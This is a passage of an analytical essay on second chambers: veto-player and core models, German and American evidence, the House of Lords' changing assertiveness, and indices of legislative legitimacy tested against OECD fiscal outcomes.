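A second quarrel began when the official gazette published the measure as Law 32743, under a heading that said the Senate had made the law. Only the Senate's officers had signed it. The president of the Deputies, Óscar Reto, demanded a correction, according to Gestión's *Ley de facultades legislativas* (2026). In Crónica Viva's *Constitucionalistas sostienen que las leyes las aprueba el Congreso* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Natale Amprimo explained that the Senate may approve or change a bill, but the resulting law belongs to Congress as a whole. Torres admitted the mistake in the heading and announced an erratum, according to Gestión's *Miguel Torres anuncia fe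 de erratas para corregir autógrafa de ley* (2026). The correction did not change the law's content, but the mistake was easy to make because the Senate alone settles the final text under this procedure.

#### Proposals for change and the mining bill

Cuadros Concha (2026), in *Ahora Nación busca que Cámara de Diputados revise lo aprobado por*, reported in September that the party Ahora Nación had already introduced a bill to let the Deputies review what the Senate approves. Because Article 105 of the constitution sends the Senate's text to the president, a full right of review would probably require a constitutional amendment. The Senate would then have to vote to reduce its own power. A tighter rule on what amendments to bills may contain would be easier to adopt, although the Senate also controls its own rules of procedure.

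The next test is a bill on small-scale mining. On 4 December 2026 the Deputies voted to close a register that gives informal miners temporary legal cover on 31 December, and rejected a proposal to extend it to 2027. Miners still on the register would have until 30 June 2027 to move to the regular licensing system for small producers. Correo's *Ahora está en las manos del Senado* (2026) urged senators to approve the text unchanged before the end of the year, while conceding that the transition period is short and that the bill sets no date for ending the use of mercury.

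With a navette, an amendment made in December could send the bill back to the Deputies and make it miss the deadline, which would give senators a strong reason to leave the text alone. Peru's senators don't face that risk, because 31 of them can agree on a change, make it and send the bill to the president the same week.

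## Composition: when the two chambers want different things

A second chamber has little reason to use a veto if its majority wants the same as the majority in the first chamber. Suppose parliament can set a tax anywhere from 0 to 10. The median member of the first chamber, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, wants 6. The median member of the second chamber wants 4. If the tax is 5, the first chamber will only vote to raise it and the second will only vote to lower it, so it stays at 5. A tax at any other level from 4 to 6 would also stay unchanged. Outside that range the chambers agree on the direction, and both would cut a tax of 8 or raise a tax of 1.

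If both medians are instead at 6, each chamber accepts exactly the changes that the other accepts. The only tax they cannot change is 6, and a single chamber with that median would not change it either. The second chamber still has an absolute veto, but it does not affect the outcome.

The core is the set of policies that nobody can defeat under the voting rules. In *The core and the uncovered set of bicameral legislatures*, Tsebelis and Money (1997) define the core of a one-chamber parliament as the set of policies that no majority can replace. With two chambers, replacing a policy takes a majority in each, so the second chamber in the example widens the core from a single point, 6, to the range from 4 to 6. In *Towards a theory of bicameralism*, Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2012) add that this range includes the two medians. A tax of 6 is safe even though most members of the second chamber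 would like it lower, because no majority in the first chamber will vote to lower it.

A wider core therefore does not always help the second chamber. Its veto lets it keep the tax it wants if the tax already stands at 4, but gains it nothing if the tax stands at 6.

### Absorption

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) defines a veto player as any person or body that must agree before policy can change. A veto player is absorbed by the others when its veto blocks nothing that theirs don't already block. Suppose the two chambers want policies at 4 and 6 on a policy scale, and a president who also has a veto wants 5. The president will prefer any change that both chambers prefer, so the president's veto never matters.

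The proof uses the midpoint between any existing policy and any proposed replacement. Everyone who prefers the replacement is on its side of the midpoint. If the players at 4 and 6 are both on that side, so is anyone between them. The argument also works with more policy dimensions. For example, three veto players at the corners of a triangle absorb a fourth inside it.

How much a second chamber matters can thus depend on who else has a veto. With the first chamber at 6, the president at 4 and the second chamber at 5, the other two absorb the second chamber, so its veto makes no difference. If an election moves the second chamber to 3, its veto begins to matter and the president's no longer does, even though the constitution is unchanged.

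Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, had already used this rule to count the veto players in real parliaments. He counted no extra veto player for the second chambers of Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, because they duplicated the first. The Dutch count is out of date, since the majorities in the two houses now seldom match. Germany has two veto players with similar views when a two-party coalition controls both houses, and three with widely differing views when the opposition controls the Bundesrat.

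The rule is harder to apply where parties are loose. After the 1992 elections, Democrats held the US presidency and both houses of Congress. In 1995 Tsebelis proposed counting all three as one veto player and reported that deadlock had ended. The 2000 article treats the three as close but separate, so a shared party label was evidently not enough for absorption. It attributes the failure of President Clinton's healthcare plan to the position of existing policy, which lay between the three and left room only for small changes.

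Chambers with the same median can also require different majorities. In the US Senate, opponents can keep most bills from a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Suppose both chambers' medians are at 6, but 41 senators want 5 or less and another 41 want 7 or more. Either group can block a bill, so no policy from 5 to 7 can be changed. The political scientist David Mayhew found that about as many important laws passed when different parties controlled the branches of government as when one party controlled them all. Tsebelis uses the 60-vote rule to explain this finding, since major bills usually need some votes from the Senate minority in either case.

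A second chamber that agrees with the first about goals may still improve a bill by catching mistakes. Brown and Garlick cite a model by James Rogers in which an extra round of review brings policy closer to what legislators want even when the chambers have identical preferences. The veto then works as a check on quality, but only if members have time to read the bill.

### More than one policy dimension

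The one-dimensional result is simple because a single chamber has a stable policy, the one its median member prefers. With two dimensions, a chamber usually has no stable policy. According to a theorem by Charles Plott that Tsebelis and Money cite, a chamber with an odd number of members has a stable policy, or core, only if some member likes that policy best and the other members form pairs with exactly opposed interests. Otherwise some majority can always replace the existing policy, and another majority can replace the new one.

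A second chamber can create stability that neither chamber has alone. In the following example, each chamber has three members, who decide on a tax and a farm subsidy as a package. Of any two packages, each member prefers the one closer to his or her favorite.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First chamber** | Tax 0, subsidy 5 | Tax 1, subsidy 7 | Tax 1, subsidy 3 |
| **Second chamber** | Tax 10, subsidy 5 | Tax 9, subsidy 7 | Tax 9, subsidy 3 |

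If the first chamber decides alone, a majority can defeat any policy. For example, members 1 and 2 prefer a tax of 0.8 with a subsidy of 5.4 to a tax of 1 with a subsidy of 5, and a different pair can defeat the new policy in turn. When both chambers must agree, no alternative can defeat a subsidy of 5 with any tax from 1 to 9. The chambers disagree about the tax, so each blocks the other's changes to it. They have the same spread of views on the subsidy, and a majority in each will move any other subsidy to 5. If the second chamber had the same three views as the first, every policy could again be defeated.

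Hammond and Miller (1987), in *The Core of the Constitution*, proved more generally that two chambers and an executive veto tend to create stability, and that the legislature's right to override the executive tends to undermine it. Grofman and colleagues restate the two-dimensional result using a line that splits both chambers in half, which in the example is the line where the subsidy equals 5. If only one such line exists and the chambers' members are far enough apart, part of that line is the core.

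The result weakens with a third dimension, because many planes then split both chambers in half and a safe policy would have to lie on all of them. Tsebelis and Money (1997), in *Implications*, therefore conclude that a bicameral core is rare in more than two dimensions. Grofman and colleagues, by contrast, expect a core to exist almost always, provided members' views really vary. But the condition they cite gets harder to meet as dimensions are added. The rules must effectively require the agreement of more than half of members in two dimensions and more than two-thirds in three. Concurrent simple majorities will often fall short of two-thirds.

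Tsebelis and Money showed that even without a core, the plausible outcomes in two dimensions are limited to a band between the centres of the two chambers. The band is narrow if each chamber's members hold many distinct positions spread around its centre, because a large chamber then votes almost like a single person at that centre. Tsebelis concludes that small changes may get through where large ones cannot. The one-dimensional example is therefore still a fair guide for a government with an ambitious bill, but a poor one for minor adjustments, which different majorities may be able to pass.

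### Rules, people and majorities

Two chambers can differ in how their members are selected, which people are over-represented, and which majority controls each chamber. Lijphart codes incongruence mostly by selection and over-representation. In the models, the effect of a chamber's veto depends only on which majority controls it.

A difference in who elects the chambers can still raise the public support a bill needs. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock calculated this in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), and Grofman and colleagues reconstruct the argument. To control one chamber, a group needs just over half the voters in just over half the districts, which can be as little as a quarter of all voters. If the second chamber has the same districts, the same quarter controls both. If its districts cut across the first chamber's completely, so that the two quarters overlap only by chance, the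 group needs 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16, or 7/16, of all voters. The 1/16 is subtracted because those voters count towards both chambers.

The calculation applies to bills that a minority cares about intensely and can pass by trading votes with other groups. It assumes that the two chambers' districts are unrelated, which is rarely true. American House districts, for instance, lie inside states. Buchanan and Tullock themselves observed that American farmers had a ready-made coalition in both houses. If the same people are over-represented in both chambers, the second chamber does not protect everyone else from them.

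Over-representing small units in one chamber changes that chamber's median only if the small units want something different from the large ones. Suppose a federation has one large state of 7 million people and four small states of 1 million each. The first chamber has one seat per million people, 11 in all. The second has one seat per state, so the small states hold four of its five seats with little more than a third of the population. All members from the large state want a policy of 6.

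| What members from the four small states want | First chamber's median | Second chamber's median | Policies that cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 and 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 only |

The small states have the same number of seats in both rows, but in the second row they disagree, with two on each side of the large state, so their extra seats cancel out.

The effect can also change over time even if the seats stay the same. According to beSpacific's *Visualizing Political Bias in Bicameral Legislatures*, a repost from The Economist, the least populous American states have always had extra weight in the Senate, but in recent years smaller states have become more Republican.

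National parties can erase the difference even when the small states are united. In the first row, all the small states' members want 4. Suppose one party holds six of the large state's seats and the seats of two small states in the first chamber, and the large state's seat and those of the same two small states in the second. Its 11 legislators meet before the vote. The seven from the large state want 6 and the four from small states want 4, so the party adopts 6. All its members vote for the policy, which passes the second chamber by three votes to two, although four of the five members there prefer 4.

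Tsebelis distinguishes cohesion, how much party members agree before discussing a subject, from discipline, the party's ability to control how they vote afterwards. The party in the example has little cohesion and perfect discipline. A second chamber that represents states equally is most likely to vote differently from the first if parties lack discipline or if different parties win in the small states.

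### German labour policy with and without parties

König, in *Bicameralism and Party Politics in Germany*, estimated how much party voting changes the effect of the Bundesrat. The data came from 125 organisations, including the state governments and the parties in the Bundestag, that answered a survey on 32 labour and social policy proposals from the 1980s. König used the answers to place each party and state on two scales, one for labour market regulation and one for social programmes.

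The Bundesrat then had 41 votes. States governed by the Social Democrats, the national opposition, had 18, and four states that supported Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government also had 18. Baden-Württemberg, which was aligned with the government but wanted labour rules to stay roughly as they were, had the deciding 5.

König compared three situations, using the same measured positions each time:

- Without party voting, any parties or states could combine to form a majority. The two chambers had different centres, and the model left little room for change. The result also depended on procedure, since it moved towards the Bundestag's position on bills where the Bundestag could override the Bundesrat.
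- With government majorities in both houses, only the governing parties and their states took part in forming a majority. The centres moved close together and the model predicted deregulation and cuts in social programmes, whichever procedure applied. The proposals that actually became law added up to a shift in that direction.
- With an opposition majority in the Bundesrat, the centres lay on nearly opposite sides of existing policy, and almost nothing could change.

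König found a similar bias towards existing policy whether the opposition controlled the Bundesrat or members did not vote by party, although German critics had blamed parties for deadlock under opposition control. Parties had a larger effect when the same side controlled both houses, because they removed the second check.

König simulated an opposition majority by giving each Social Democratic state one extra vote, so the result does not show how states behaved when the opposition held the Bundesrat in the 1990s. The model also probably understates the effect of formal powers. Where the Bundestag can override an objection, the model gives the Bundesrat less bargaining weight but still requires both houses to gain from a deal, even though a determined Bundestag majority could go ahead alone.

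Some state governments fit neither camp because they combine parties that oppose each other in the Bundestag. The partners often agree in their coalition contract to abstain in the Bundesrat. As König explains, an abstention counts against a bill that needs the Bundesrat's consent and in favour of a bill on which the Bundestag can override the Bundesrat. Abstaining can therefore help or hurt the national government, depending on the type of bill.

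### Evidence from American state legislatures

The effect of composition is easier to measure in the American states, because 49 of them have two chambers with equal formal powers. But they cannot show the effect of giving territorial units equal seats, because Supreme Court decisions in the 1960s required both chambers to be apportioned by population. The remaining differences between the chambers are in party, ideology and how districts are drawn.

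In Brown and Garlick's data for 2009 to 2018, chambers passed an average of 73.4 per cent of the bills that reached them from the other house. Each observation covers one state over two years. Besides ideological distance, Brown and Garlick tested whether split party control of the two houses lowered this share, and measured professionalism in three ways. The following table gives the predicted effect of raising each factor from a fairly low value (one standard deviation below its average) to a fairly high one (one standard deviation above).

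| Factor | Change in the share of bills the other chamber passes |
|---|---|
| Length of session | 11 percentage points lower |
| Combined index of pay, staff and session length | 11 to 12 points lower |
| Total spending per legislator | About 9 points lower |
| Different parties control the chambers | About 3 to 4 points lower |
| Ideological distance between the chambers | 2 to 3.5 points lower |

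Neither pay nor staff spending had a clear effect once session length was counted separately. Ideological distance was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in any model, and split party control was not significant in one of three. When California was excluded, the estimates for composition weakened further, while those for professionalism held steady or grew.

The table may understate the importance of party control. Different parties controlled the two chambers in only 9 per cent of the observations, about 16 cases, so a one-standard-deviation change is much smaller than a switch from united to split control. That switch lowers the share by 5 to 6 points, about half the effect of session length, but the estimate is imprecise because there are so few cases.

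Brown and Garlick distinguish two ways equal chambers can work. In balancing bicameralism each house checks the other's bills, while in parallel bicameralism each concentrates on its own bills and passes the other's. Utah's short sessions lead to the parallel kind. Its senate rules require two floor votes on a bill, but 58 per cent of the house bills that passed got only one, compared with 33 per cent of the senate's own. The link between professionalism and passage was no different when the chambers were ideologically far apart. Brown and Garlick infer that legislators with little time pass the other house's bills because they cannot examine them all, rather than because they trust their colleagues.

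A lower passage rate does not always mean closer scrutiny. Massachusetts, which is not in the dataset, has one of the most professional legislatures. In 2018 its senate president held up a bill on horse racing, and racing became temporarily illegal in the state as a result. According to Brown and Garlick, the delay was retaliation against the speaker of the house for inaction on one of the senate's priorities. Democrats controlled both chambers, and the dispute had little to do with the content of the bill.

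The passage rate also leaves out bills that the first chamber never sends because it expects the second to reject them. König makes this point about Germany, where a government may not introduce a bill that an opposition Bundesrat would defeat. The second chamber could then greatly affect what the government attempts without changing the rejection rate. If state legislators behave the same way, Brown and Garlick's estimates understate the effect of composition. Their results are good evidence about what happens to bills that reach the other chamber, but weaker evidence about composition's total influence on law.

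A second chamber can also influence bills without rejecting them, by making amendments. Makse (2022), in *Bicameral Distinctiveness in American State Legislatures*, designed the index of seats, constituencies and split party representation to measure how far two chambers offer separate routes to influence over policy. The index varies widely between states that Lijphart's scheme would treat as much the same, and eastern states tend to score higher. Makse found that a second chamber's amendments vary systematically with the index.

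When Brown and Garlick added Makse's index to their own models, it had no significant effect on whether bills passed. The two findings are compatible because a chamber that can amend a bill has less need to reject it, and members with different constituents may change a bill's wording and then vote for it. Brown and Garlick chose not to study amendments because some help a bill pass and others are meant to defeat it, and they could not distinguish the two in their data. Counting amendments shows that the second chamber is active, but measuring its effect on policy would also require comparing each bill's text before and after amendment.

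## Whether a chamber is accepted as entitled to use its powers

The bargaining and voting models assume that legislators use a veto whenever it would bring policy closer to what they want. Willumsen, Goetz and Stecker question that assumption in a study of the Australian Senate. The reasons to doubt it are more obvious in Britain and Canada, where members of the unelected second chambers have often left substantial powers unused.

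In *Rethinking Bicameral Strength*, Meg Russell argues that perceived legitimacy is a third dimension of strength, alongside formal powers and composition. Every second chamber has to challenge a house that voters elected, so its members need some standing of their own. As *Perceived legitimacy as a third dimension of bicameralism* (Hruška, 2025) summarises it, public support gives members the confidence to challenge the government and makes the government more likely to take the challenge seriously. Members hesitate to use their powers without this support, and enough of it can partly make up for powers they lack.

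Lijphart treated legitimacy as part of symmetry. If the two are separate, a chamber can gain strength while its formal powers stay the same. Russell thinks this happened in Britain.

### The House of Lords before and after 1999

The Lords can delay most bills for about a year and financial bills for a month. They have an absolute veto over bills that start in their own house, roughly a third of the total, and over secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing acts. Russell shows that peers rarely used these powers before 1999. They rejected secondary legislation once in the twentieth century. Under the Salisbury convention, they did not reject bills that carried out the governing party's manifesto promises.

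The 1999 reform removed 667 hereditary peers from the House of Lords. Of the 640 hereditary peers registered to attend just before it, 301 took the Conservative whip and 19 the Labour whip, so many people expected the Labour government to be defeated less often. Defeats rose instead, though not to the level of the 1970s, so a better test than the number of defeats is what peers did when the Commons rejected their amendments. They could drop an amendment or insist on it, which sent the bill back to the Commons again.

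| Parliament | Governing party | Average defeats a year | Bills on which peers insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–9 | Labour | 75 | 4 |
| 1979–97 (four parliaments) | Conservative | 11 to 15 | 3 |
| 1997–2001 | Labour | 27 before the reform, 24 after | 5 |
| 2001–5 | Labour | 63 | 17 |
| 2005–7 | Labour | 43 | 11 |

In the three years from October 1974, the Commons rejected more than 400 Lords amendments, and peers gave way on almost all of them. Yet the Conservatives had about twice as many active peers as Labour, so they usually had the votes to insist. After 2001 peers defeated the government somewhat less often but insisted on four times as many bills. Party numbers alone don't explain this change, but a stronger sense among peers that they were entitled to insist would.

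Other explanations are possible. Tony Blair's large majorities left few other checks on the government, and some of its bills, such as those on terrorism and identity cards, were unusually contentious. Peers had also insisted four times on changes to a European elections bill in 1997–8, before the hereditary peers left.

Surveys give more direct evidence about legitimacy. In 2007, 76 per cent of peers who responded to a survey said the reform had made the Lords more legitimate, and 86 per cent said peers had become more confident in demanding policy changes. Peers have an interest in believing this, but 57 per cent of MPs in a 2004 survey also thought the Lords had become more legitimate. In a 2005 poll, about two-thirds of the public thought the Lords were at least sometimes justified in blocking bills with little public support.

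Many of the defeats changed the law. Russell and a colleague followed 274 separate defeats from 1999 to 2006. The Commons accepted the Lords' position wholly or substantially in 110 of them (40 per cent), made very minor concessions in 17 per cent, and rejected the Lords' position outright in 42 per cent. Peers were more likely to win on major policies than on minor ones.

The Lords did not win all of these on their own. Ministers sometimes gave way because Labour rebels in the Commons agreed with the peers, and when the government tried to reverse a Lords amendment on religious hatred, it lost in the Commons as well. But counting defeats also misses other forms of influence, such as amendments that the government itself brings forward under pressure. In the 2007 survey, 54 per cent of peers considered such amendments a very important form of influence, compared with 33 per cent for defeats.

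### The British record to 2026

In 2009, Russell expected defeats in the Lords to stay high under a future Conservative government. Evidence from the next few years was mixed. According to Lord Grocott, a Labour peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2015), David Cameron's government lost about 20 votes a year in its first five years, more than Margaret Thatcher's governments but far fewer than Labour's. However, Cameron was in coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who usually decided votes in the Lords. Of the Labour government's 283 defeats between 1999 and 2005, only 12 came when the Liberal Democrats supported it.

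In October 2015, after the coalition had ended, peers held up regulations to cut tax credits, which top up the incomes of low-paid workers and families. Ministers said the cuts would save £4.4 billion in their first year and that the Lords had never before held up purely financial regulations. The government dropped the cuts the next month, but it also ordered a review of the Lords' powers, so peers risked losing a power because they had used it after long leaving it alone.

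Russell's prediction eventually proved right. Holyrood's *Broken record* (2022) reported that peers defeated Boris Johnson's government a record 129 times in the 2021–2 session. Rodgers's *Ping Pong* counted 14 defeats on a single day.

Frequent defeats do not always change much, though. In 2024 the Lords voted repeatedly against a bill to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. In *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?*, Ridley-Castle (2024) cites a report that the government lost all seven votes in one round, but the bill still became law that April. In *Written evidence* to a parliamentary committee, James and Renwick describe the Lords as usually a "soft" check, which a government can overrule if it accepts the political consequences.

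Labour returned to power in July 2024 and had lost 98 votes in the Lords by 28 October 2025, according to a University College London count that Lightnews (2025) reposted. That is about 75 a year, the same rate as in the late 1970s. Peers pressed some disputes harder than others. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Lords (2025)* lists votes on 24 November in which they rejected motions to continue disputes over a planning bill and an immigration bill. On 10 December they carried one motion against the government on the Employment Rights Bill and rejected another.

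The session lasted until April 2026, and two disputes continued into its final days. On 20 April peers voted 219 to 144 to insist on amendments to a pensions bill, according to UK Parliament's *Pension Schemes Bill* (2026). In the other dispute, over a bill on children's welfare and schools, ministers offered to update Parliament within six months of the bill's passage if they had not acted by then. Peers rejected the offer, and on 22 April the Commons rejected the peers' alternative by 260 votes to 161, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026).

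Peers then insisted by 316 votes to 165 on 27 April, according to UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). Bills that have not passed by the end of a session normally lapse, so delay harms the government most at this point. Conservatives cast 184 of the 316 votes for insisting, and 143 of the 219 on the pensions bill. Peers may have felt entitled to resist, but most of those who did belonged to the main opposition party.

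Parliament passed a law in the same session to remove the last hereditary peers, as noted in the king's speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It will be hard to tell whether this makes the Lords more assertive, because peers were already defeating the government often.

The Lords has continued to show restraint at second reading, the first vote on a bill's general principles. In the 2007 survey, 66 per cent of peers agreed that the chamber should not block government bills at this stage, but only 23 per cent said it should not block secondary legislation. In December 2026 the Lords gave a second reading to a bill on the legacy of the Troubles in Northern Ireland, although the Conservatives objected that it did too little to protect army veterans from prosecution (*Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment*, The Irish Times, 2026).

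### Insisting and yielding over AI and copyright

In 2025, peers gave way over the Data (Use and Access) Bill even though they had the power to stop it for good. The Lords wanted AI companies to disclose which copyright works they had used to build their models. The Commons rejected the Lords' amendments, and the bill went back and forth between the Houses in May and early June.

One version of the demand, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, would have required the government to publish a draft bill on transparency for copyright owners. This version covered any business that made an AI model available and either had a significant number of British users or targeted them, so companies could not avoid it by operating from abroad. It would not have bound the companies until Parliament passed a further law.

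"HL" in the bill's title means that it began in the House of Lords, so peers had an absolute veto and could have continued the navette until the government compromised or abandoned the bill. In the bargaining model, a patient second chamber would get a large share of what it wanted.

Instead, the Lords yielded in June, and the bill became law without the disclosure rules. During the dispute, ministers had accepted duties to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, but these were much less than peers had asked for.

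On Russell's account, this would be a case of unelected members deferring to the elected house after making their case several times. But peers also had a practical reason to stop, since a veto would have killed the bill's many unrelated measures on the use of data. One example cannot show which reason mattered more, but it shows that an absolute veto can give a chamber much less influence than the model predicts.

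### Canada's Senate

Canada's Senate is the clearer case of unused power, since it can reject almost any bill but rarely does. In 1988 its Liberal majority held up legislation for a free trade agreement with the United States until voters had a say in an election. The government won, and the senators let the legislation pass.

According to Hicks (2019), scholars of parliamentary government long believed that an appointed Senate was compatible with a cabinet responsible to the Commons because senators would defer. They feared that elected senators would try to use all their powers, so limiting those powers seemed the only way to combine an elected Senate with the existing system.

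Deference does not necessarily make a chamber popular. Mueller and colleagues note that Stephen Harper, prime minister from 2006 to 2015, repeatedly questioned whether Canada's Senate should exist while he was in office. They think that minor reforms after 2015 may make the Senate more legitimate in the long term.

### Measuring legitimacy

Mueller and colleagues built the most ambitious index of second chambers that includes legitimacy. They divide legitimacy into three parts and give a chamber up to one point for each:

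- **Input legitimacy** concerns who chooses the members. A chamber gets the point if voters elect its members directly or if regional governments sit in it. Appointment and indirect election earn nothing.
- **Throughput legitimacy** concerns how the chamber works. An expert on parliamentary debate, André Bächtiger, rated the quality of deliberation in each chamber from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more earns the point.
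- **Output legitimacy** concerns whether people are satisfied with what the chamber does. The index gives the point if there have been no serious attempts to abolish or radically reform the chamber in recent decades.

The researchers then added the result, which ranges from 0 to 3, to Lijphart's score, after lowering that score by one point for Germany and half a point for Britain. Parliaments with one chamber kept a score of 1.

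| Country | Input | Throughput | Output | Adjusted Lijphart score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Germany | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Italy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Britain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Ireland | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
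| Spain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Czech Republic | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Austria | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Belgium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Britain and Canada both score 3 on the index, although British peers defeat the government dozens of times a year and Canadian senators seldom use their veto. The replacement of hereditary peers with appointed ones led Russell to propose the third dimension, but it leaves the input score unchanged because inheritance and appointment both score zero.

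Some of the coding is questionable too. Voters directly elect 98 per cent of Italy's senators and 78 per cent of Spain's, but Italy gets a full point for input and Spain gets none. The researchers regard Spain's small provinces and its regional parliaments as poor channels for regional interests, but Italy's Senate does not represent regional governments either. If Spain also received the point, its total would be 4, the same as France's.

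The throughput score depends on one person's judgement. Eleven of the 14 chambers are rated 1, just below the threshold. According to Bächtiger's notes, the US Senate used to merit a 2 but fell below that as the parties became more polarised. With a 2, it would tie with Switzerland at 7. The researchers would have preferred surveys of citizens and politicians, but they found no cross-country surveys about second chambers.

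Reform attempts are an even weaker measure, because people try to reform second chambers for opposite reasons. Critics of the Dutch Senate call it redundant when it doesn't use its veto and undemocratic when it does. In Austria, 91 per cent of respondents in 2005 said they did not know what the second chamber was for. A government may also attack a chamber because it is effective, in which case the chamber scores lower on the index because it is strong. Hruška adds that reform attempts can be part of a politician's strategy or of a wider attack on democratic checks.

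Vercesi's earlier measure, which Mueller and colleagues describe, relies on official rules instead. Its first part rates how members are selected, from 0 for a wholly hereditary chamber to 10 for a wholly elected one. The second gives points for the groups the chamber is meant to represent: one for experts and eminent people, two for interest groups, three for minorities and four for territories. Vercesi applied the measure to the ten largest EU member states without presidential systems, which then included Britain, and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1.

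On this measure the Spanish and French senates score highest, at 0.65, and the House of Lords scores lowest, at 0.15. Mueller and colleagues give Spain no points for legitimacy and Britain one, so the two measures rank Spain and Britain in opposite orders. Official rules are easier to check than an expert's judgement, but they can't show whether people accept a chamber. The two parts of Vercesi's measure are also negatively correlated, so it is doubtful that their sum measures a single thing.

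### Adding or multiplying

Mueller and colleagues considered multiplying legitimacy by Lijphart's score instead of adding the two, and report that both methods produce almost identical indices. The general order is almost the same, but the choice matters for chambers like Canada's. Multiplying would give Switzerland a score of 12, Britain 2, and Canada, the Netherlands and Spain 0.

Adding legitimacy to power means that a point of legitimacy counts the same however little power a chamber has. The researchers defend this by observing that people often comply with bodies they consider illegitimate, and that even a highly legitimate body cannot impose its will without formal powers. The first observation supports addition, but the second supports multiplication because it implies that legitimacy is worth little without power.

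Russell's argument also supports multiplying formal powers by legitimacy, because legitimacy matters mainly through its effect on how members use their powers. But it would be absurd to give the Dutch Senate a score of zero, below a parliament with no second chamber, when the Senate can veto every bill. A better formula would let legitimacy raise or lower the value of formal powers without reducing it to zero.

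### What the index predicts

The index was tested on 29 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Fourteen have two chambers and 15 have one. The test used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. The other factors were national income per head, the share of people over 65, the share of left-wing parties in government, and how widely the electoral system and cabinet spread power.

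The table below shows the change in each outcome associated with a one-point increase in the index, with standard errors in brackets. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | New index | Adjusted Lijphart score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending, % of GDP | −1.5 (0.7)* | −1.8 (1.2) |
| Tax revenue, % of GDP | −1.3 (0.6)* | −1.5 (1.0) |
| Public employees, % of employment | −2.0 (0.6)* | −3.2 (0.9)* |
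| Central government's share of revenue, % | −4.9 (1.4)* | −8.1 (2.2)* |
| Central government's share of spending, % | −4.0 (1.7)* | −7.4 (2.5)* |
| Regional self-rule, index points | +3.1 (0.7)* | +5.4 (1.0)* |
| Number of changes to existing policy | −2.8 (2.6) | −4.8 (4.1) |
| Number of liberalising reforms | +9.1 (7.6) | +17.6 (11.9) |
| Total extent of liberalisation | +2.5 (7.5) | +4.9 (11.9) |

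Switzerland scores four points more than Canada, for example, so the model would predict government spending to be lower in Switzerland by about 6 per cent of GDP, other things being equal.

Adding legitimacy to Lijphart's score makes the results for spending and tax significant and improves the model's fit for both, but it worsens the fit for the three measures of decentralisation. Mueller and colleagues note that the coefficients for decentralisation are much larger with Lijphart's score alone, and suggest that his index may focus too much on federalism. But most of that difference comes from the scales, since Lijphart's index runs from 1 to 4 and the one with legitimacy runs from 1 to 7. On either index, an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries, goes with a central government share of revenue about 8.5 percentage points lower.

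None of the three results for reform activity is statistically significant. The researchers conclude that strong second chambers have no impact on liberalising reforms, but the estimates are too imprecise to show this. For each additional index point, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 fewer changes to existing policy to 3 more. The researchers also suggest that two effects may cancel out, since second chambers can block reforms but have often leaned to the centre-right, which tends to favour liberalisation.

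Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes. Federalism is a particular problem because federations usually have strong second chambers and give their regions more control over money, and the regressions do not control for federalism separately. More than half the countries also score 1, so the results partly compare two-chamber parliaments with single-chamber ones. With only 14 second chambers, the data provide little evidence of what legitimacy adds once a country has a second chamber.

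### Is election what makes a chamber legitimate?

Many people think a second chamber can gain legitimacy only through direct election. After the Commons voted in 2007 for a largely or wholly elected upper house, a FindLaw column called electing the Lords "a no-brainer" for democracy. The Canadian debate supports part of this view, since even opponents of an elected Senate expected election to make senators more willing to use their powers.

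But a chamber can gain confidence without being elected. Appointed peers became more assertive after 1999, and members of Germany's Bundesrat draw their authority from the state governments they belong to. Election doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Australians elect their Senate directly, but governments have still tried to curb its powers by referendum, according to *The Australian Senate*. When that paper was written, voters had approved only eight of 44 proposed constitutional amendments, and none of the eight had greatly reduced the Senate's powers. The Senate has kept those powers partly because the constitution is so hard to change.

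The Czech Senate shows how differently members and voters can see an elected chamber. Turnout in its elections averages 37 per cent in the first round and 21.7 per cent in the second, so Mueller and colleagues gave it only half a point for input. Hruška interviewed 14 of the 81 senators and 30 members of the public. Most of the senators thought low turnout did not make the Senate less legitimate, because everyone was free to vote. They saw themselves as winners of personal contests and took pride in their calmer debates.

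The citizens cared more about what the Senate achieved, and many could not say what it did. Some thought it slowed government down, while others thought it had no real power. They tended to see low turnout as a result, not a cause, of the Senate's low standing. The interviews are too few to represent Czech opinion, but they show why a single legitimacy score can mislead.

Hruška argues that senators' own view of whether their chamber is entitled to use its powers matters most, because they decide whether to act. This is convincing for the decision to use a veto. The outcome of a veto also depends on whether the government expects voters to take its side, and the public's view matters more for that.

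The question is practical again in Britain, where the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed wholesale reform of the Lords. Horne (2026), in *The Challenge of Lords Reform*, prefers gradual change and argues that the house revises bills well because its members have expertise and work together across parties. Russell expected a house elected by proportional representation to put even more pressure on governments to negotiate. If so, electing the Lords without changing their powers would probably make them stronger, whether or not they revised bills any better.

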